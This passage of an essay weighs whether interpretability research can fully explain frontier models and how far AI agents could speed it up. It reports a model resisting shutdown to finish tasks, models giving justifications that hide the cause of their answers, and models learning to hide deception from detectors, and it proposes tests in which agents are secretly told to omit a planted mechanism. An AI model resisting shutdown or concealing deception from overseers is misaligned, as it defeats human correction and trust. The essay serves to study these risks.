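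Nanda also thinks simpler methods are often enough. His team studied a model that interfered with attempts to shut it down while it was solving maths problems. They started by reading the reasoning the model wrote before it acted, and found that it was trying to finish the problems it had been given. When they told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than the task, it stopped resisting, and they did not need to look for a circuit.

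This only works if the written reasoning is informative. Nanda also worked on a study in which researchers asked models which of two elements had the larger atomic number, then asked again with the order swapped. The models sometimes gave inconsistent answers, and they justified each answer without mentioning the order. For cases like these, researchers may still need to look inside the model.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the goal of full understanding, but he gives no date for reaching it and concedes that it may be impossible. He compares pursuing that goal to using a debugger, which lets a programmer inspect a program as it runs, instead of adding print statements and guessing from the output. He also argues that developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working. Future AI will probably be very different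 from current models, so he thinks this knowledge is worth more than a fix that happens to work today.

Gao's next milestone is an interpretable GPT-1, which he expects would teach researchers a lot about how to produce an interpretable GPT-2. GPT-1 has about 117 million parameters, so reaching the size of Mistral Large 4 would take roughly four tenfold steps. If each step took a year, researchers would get there four years after finishing GPT-1. But the steps might not take equally long, and nobody has completed the first one.

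In the most recent forecast, *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Success would mean finding explanations of trained models automatically and using them to predict behaviour that random testing would miss. People might not be able to read those explanations, so even success could fall short of a complete account.

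### Is the goal a mistake?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the goal itself in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that AI models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up every neuron's contribution. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead, and advise people to assume that the mechanistic approach won't work.

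One of their arguments is about compression. A frontier model's parameters fill terabytes, while a paragraph fills less than a kilobyte, which is a billionth of a terabyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A longer summary would still have to leave things out, starting with the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

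This is a good argument against explanations that a person could read in one sitting. It is weaker against a searchable database, which could keep the unusual cases. But, as one of Gao's commenters objected, something elsewhere in the database might overturn any answer a person looked up.

Software could search for such exceptions. The commenter's definition of full human understanding excludes this, because it requires a person to answer questions without simply delegating to another system. If we drop that requirement, the limits of human memory matter much less, but people have to trust the software. The commenter still wants researchers to continue most of this work, partly because it is more likely than simpler methods to apply to very different future systems, but he objects to presenting something probably impossible as the goal.

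Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite past setbacks in the field. In 2021, researchers found that a neuron in BERT, an early language model, seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished when they used different texts. In March 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority, after they had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

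These failures are a good reason to distrust early results, but they are a poor guide to what automation could do, because for most of that time a small number of people were doing the work largely by hand. Another of Gao's commenters calls an approach promising if it "could lead somewhere given 10 years of effort, plus maybe lots of AI labour". By that standard, an approach can be promising despite slow progress so far. The commenter also gives a reason for wanting more than simple tools. If developers train a model until a detector stops finding deception, the model may have learned to hide the deception from the detector. Someone who understood what had gone wrong inside the model might be able to fix the cause.

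Ten years from Gao's post would be the end of 2035, close to the later end of Amodei's range. But the commenter offers ten years as a standard for judging research, not as a forecast.

### How much of a model would be enough?

A partial account might arrive much sooner than a complete one, but its usefulness would depend on which part is missing. Interpretability researchers and sceptics debated this point in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023).

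Suppose explanations of GPT-4 are scored by how well they predict text, from 0 for a predictor that uses only the frequencies of words or pairs of words to 100 for GPT-4 itself. Much of the score comes from ordinary grammar and common facts, which far weaker models also capture. One participant estimated that an explanation scoring less than 98 would predict text no better than GPT-3.5, the model before GPT-4. An explanation that scored 90 might therefore leave out everything that made GPT-4 more capable than GPT-3.5, including any new dangers. The participant estimated that explanations of large models would need to score around 99, but described this as rough arithmetic that needed checking.

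Another participant replied that GPT-4 outperforms the other model mostly by doing much better in a few crucial places, so researchers could study those places without explaining 99 percent of everything. A partial account would then be more useful, provided that researchers could identify the places in advance. The same participant agreed that a plan to list every feature and prove that none is deceptive would need near-perfect coverage, something like 99.9 percent.

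Current explanations fall far below either figure. Induction heads are among the best-known parts of language models, yet participants guessed that a program following the textbook rule would recover only 10 to 20 percent of what the heads contribute. McDougall and colleagues reached 77 percent for head 10.7 of GPT-2 small with a looser description, but only 30 to 40 percent with a more specific one.

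If the sceptics are right about which part would still be unexplained, even a project that was 95 percent finished by the time a model was released might have explained the model's grammar and general knowledge but not the abilities that worried people.

### What AI systems can already do

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, measures AI ability by the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, reached at least 16 hours, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Gao's team needed about a day to explain an easy circuit, so on length alone, some interpretability work is already within reach. But METR's tasks are mostly software problems that a program can grade, and an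 explanation of a circuit is much harder to grade.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and the figure is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It shows how quickly a company can delegate research to AI, but not how many of the results would convince an outside expert.

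*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents questions from two unpublished projects and compared their work with the original research. The agents did all the engineering, but the experts who had done the original projects rejected both results. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, though the outcome resembles the tests of interpretability agents, which often ran good experiments and then drew the wrong conclusion.

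Interpretability might be easier to automate than most other safety research. In May 2026, *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?* ranked it second of ten fields, behind scalable oversight, which develops ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The post gives interpretability five out of five for feedback quality, since researchers can change something inside a model and see whether its output changes. It gives four out of five for economic incentive, because the same research could help companies build more capable models.

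The top score for feedback seems too generous for full reverse-engineering. An agent can quickly test whether turning up a feature makes a model write about cats, but it is harder to test whether "cats" is the feature's whole meaning or whether a list of features is complete. The post calls its ranking rough and predicts that people will still have to supply new ideas. Commenters disagreed about the order. One thought comprehensive reverse-engineering might be the exception to a rule that the most important parts of safety research are the hardest to automate. Another expected every field to be automated at about the same time, once models can do open-ended exploration.

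### Why the last 10 percent matters

The work that people keep doing limits how much automation can speed up the whole project. If people still do a share h of the work, and AI does the rest s times faster, then:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

Suppose a project would take people 100 days, and AI can do 90 days' worth of it 100 times faster. The AI part then takes 0.9 days and the human part still takes 10, so the whole project takes 10.9 days, which is only about 9 times faster.

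| Share of the work that stays human | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

Once AI does its part 100 times faster than people would, making it faster still hardly helps unless people also hand over more of the work. If people keep 10 percent of the work, infinitely fast AI would raise the overall speed-up only from 9.2 times to 10. Cutting the human share to 1 percent would raise it to 50, even with AI still only 100 times faster.

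Describing 34 million features, estimated earlier at 9,400 person-years, would take 150 people about 63 years. If people still had to do 10 percent of the work, it would take them just under seven years, and if they had to do 1 percent, about 15 months. Both shorter figures assume that the AI's work is correct the first time.

Human review alone could prevent the larger speed-up. If a person spends one minute reviewing each description that would have taken half an hour to write, the project can't run more than 30 times faster, no matter how fast the AI is. Reviewing only a sample would remove that limit but leave most individual mistakes uncorrected.

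The formula also assumes that a larger team could divide up all the human work, but some of it can't be divided. A thousand reviewers can check a thousand descriptions at once, but a better definition of a feature might come from one person after three years of thought, and hiring a thousand people wouldn't necessarily bring it sooner. *Returning to ARC* predicts that conceptual research by AI systems may remain "slop" that looks good in the short term, and that even very competent systems will struggle to divide up some work when there is little calendar time.

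### If capabilities research speeds up too

AI companies will use the same agents to build more powerful models. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does, mainly because capabilities research has clearer measures of success and depends more on engineering than on new insights. The forecast took about a week of work and relies on a model that its author describes as highly uncertain. The author suggests that safety researchers prepare now by building benchmarks and tools for automation, and that companies give them better access to AI than other researchers get.

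Suppose that at today's pace a good enough account of frontier models is seven years away, and models dangerous enough to need one are two years away. Speeding up interpretability and capabilities research equally wouldn't change the order. For the account to come first, interpretability would have to speed up more than 3.5 times as much.

Automation would still shorten the wait. If capabilities research ran ten times faster and interpretability research nine times faster, the dangerous models would arrive in about two and a half months and the account in a little over nine. The gap would shrink from five years to about seven months. Developers are much more likely to agree to a seven-month pause than to a five-year one, but the pause would be that short only if interpretability researchers could keep using AI during it.

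Estimates of the possible delay are compatible with a gap of that size. Amodei argues that well-enforced export controls on chips could give the United States and its allies a lead of one or two years over China, and that they could use part of it for interpretability. Without such a lead, he thinks competition would make any slowdown essentially impossible. ARC's executive director expects that people could gain months or years, but not decades. He considers a delay of more than four years possible but less likely than not.

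But a pause would help less if interpretability still lacked important ideas. Seven years of human work would shrink to nine months only if agents sped up the difficult thinking ninefold, as well as routine work such as labelling features.

### What evidence would settle the disagreement?

Optimists and pessimists disagree most about whether the field is short of labour or ideas. ARC's plan, for example, rests on two separate claims. The first is that everything a trained network does has a good explanation, which ARC's executive director considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network was, which he considers less likely than not. If both are true, developers could search for explanations automatically, much as they now train models. If only the first is true, the search might take too long.

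Trying to make GPT-1 interpretable would be a good test. Researchers could agree on a strict score, such as how well GPT-1 performs when an explanation's predictions replace its real activations, then give agents ten times more computing power, and then a hundred times more. If the score kept rising without new ideas from people, the main shortage would be labour, but if it stayed near zero, the field would need better concepts. ARC's networks would allow a smaller version of this test, and ARC's executive director thinks that if its plan fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

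The score might rise even if the explanations don't generalize. One reader of Gao's post asks whether researchers could find a separate explanation for each kind of text without ever finding one that covers them all. Agents could produce a million such local explanations, so the test should include text unlike any they worked on.

The sides also disagree about whether understanding today's models will help with tomorrow's. Gao expects lessons from small models to build on one another, while Wiblin raised the possibility that deception could leave a different signature in each new model. A company could test this by having the same team explain 20 behaviours in one of its frontier models and then 20 in the next, recording the hours each set took. If the second set took a tenth as long, keeping up with new models would be manageable. If it took just as long, agents would have to explain each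 model in full before the next was released. The second set would have to include some behaviours that only the newer model has, or the test would overstate how much the earlier work helped.

It is harder to test whether the agents can be trusted. *Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes between evaluating a piece of research and evaluating the process that produced it, including the AI and how developers created it. Interpretability is fairly well suited to the first kind when an explanation makes a clear prediction. If an agent claims that a group of features makes a model refuse a request, a reviewer can turn those features off and see whether the model still refuses. But no single experiment can show that an agent hasn't left something out, so people have to rely more on what they know about the agent when checking for omissions.

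Developers could measure that risk by planting a dangerous mechanism in a model and asking several agents to explain the whole model. They would secretly instruct some of the agents to leave the mechanism out or give it a harmless label. Reviewers who didn't know which agents had those instructions would then try to find the omission or false label. If they usually missed it, a complete-looking account from an untrusted agent would offer little protection against deception. Usually finding it would be encouraging, but wouldn't show that reviewers could catch agents much more capable than those tested.
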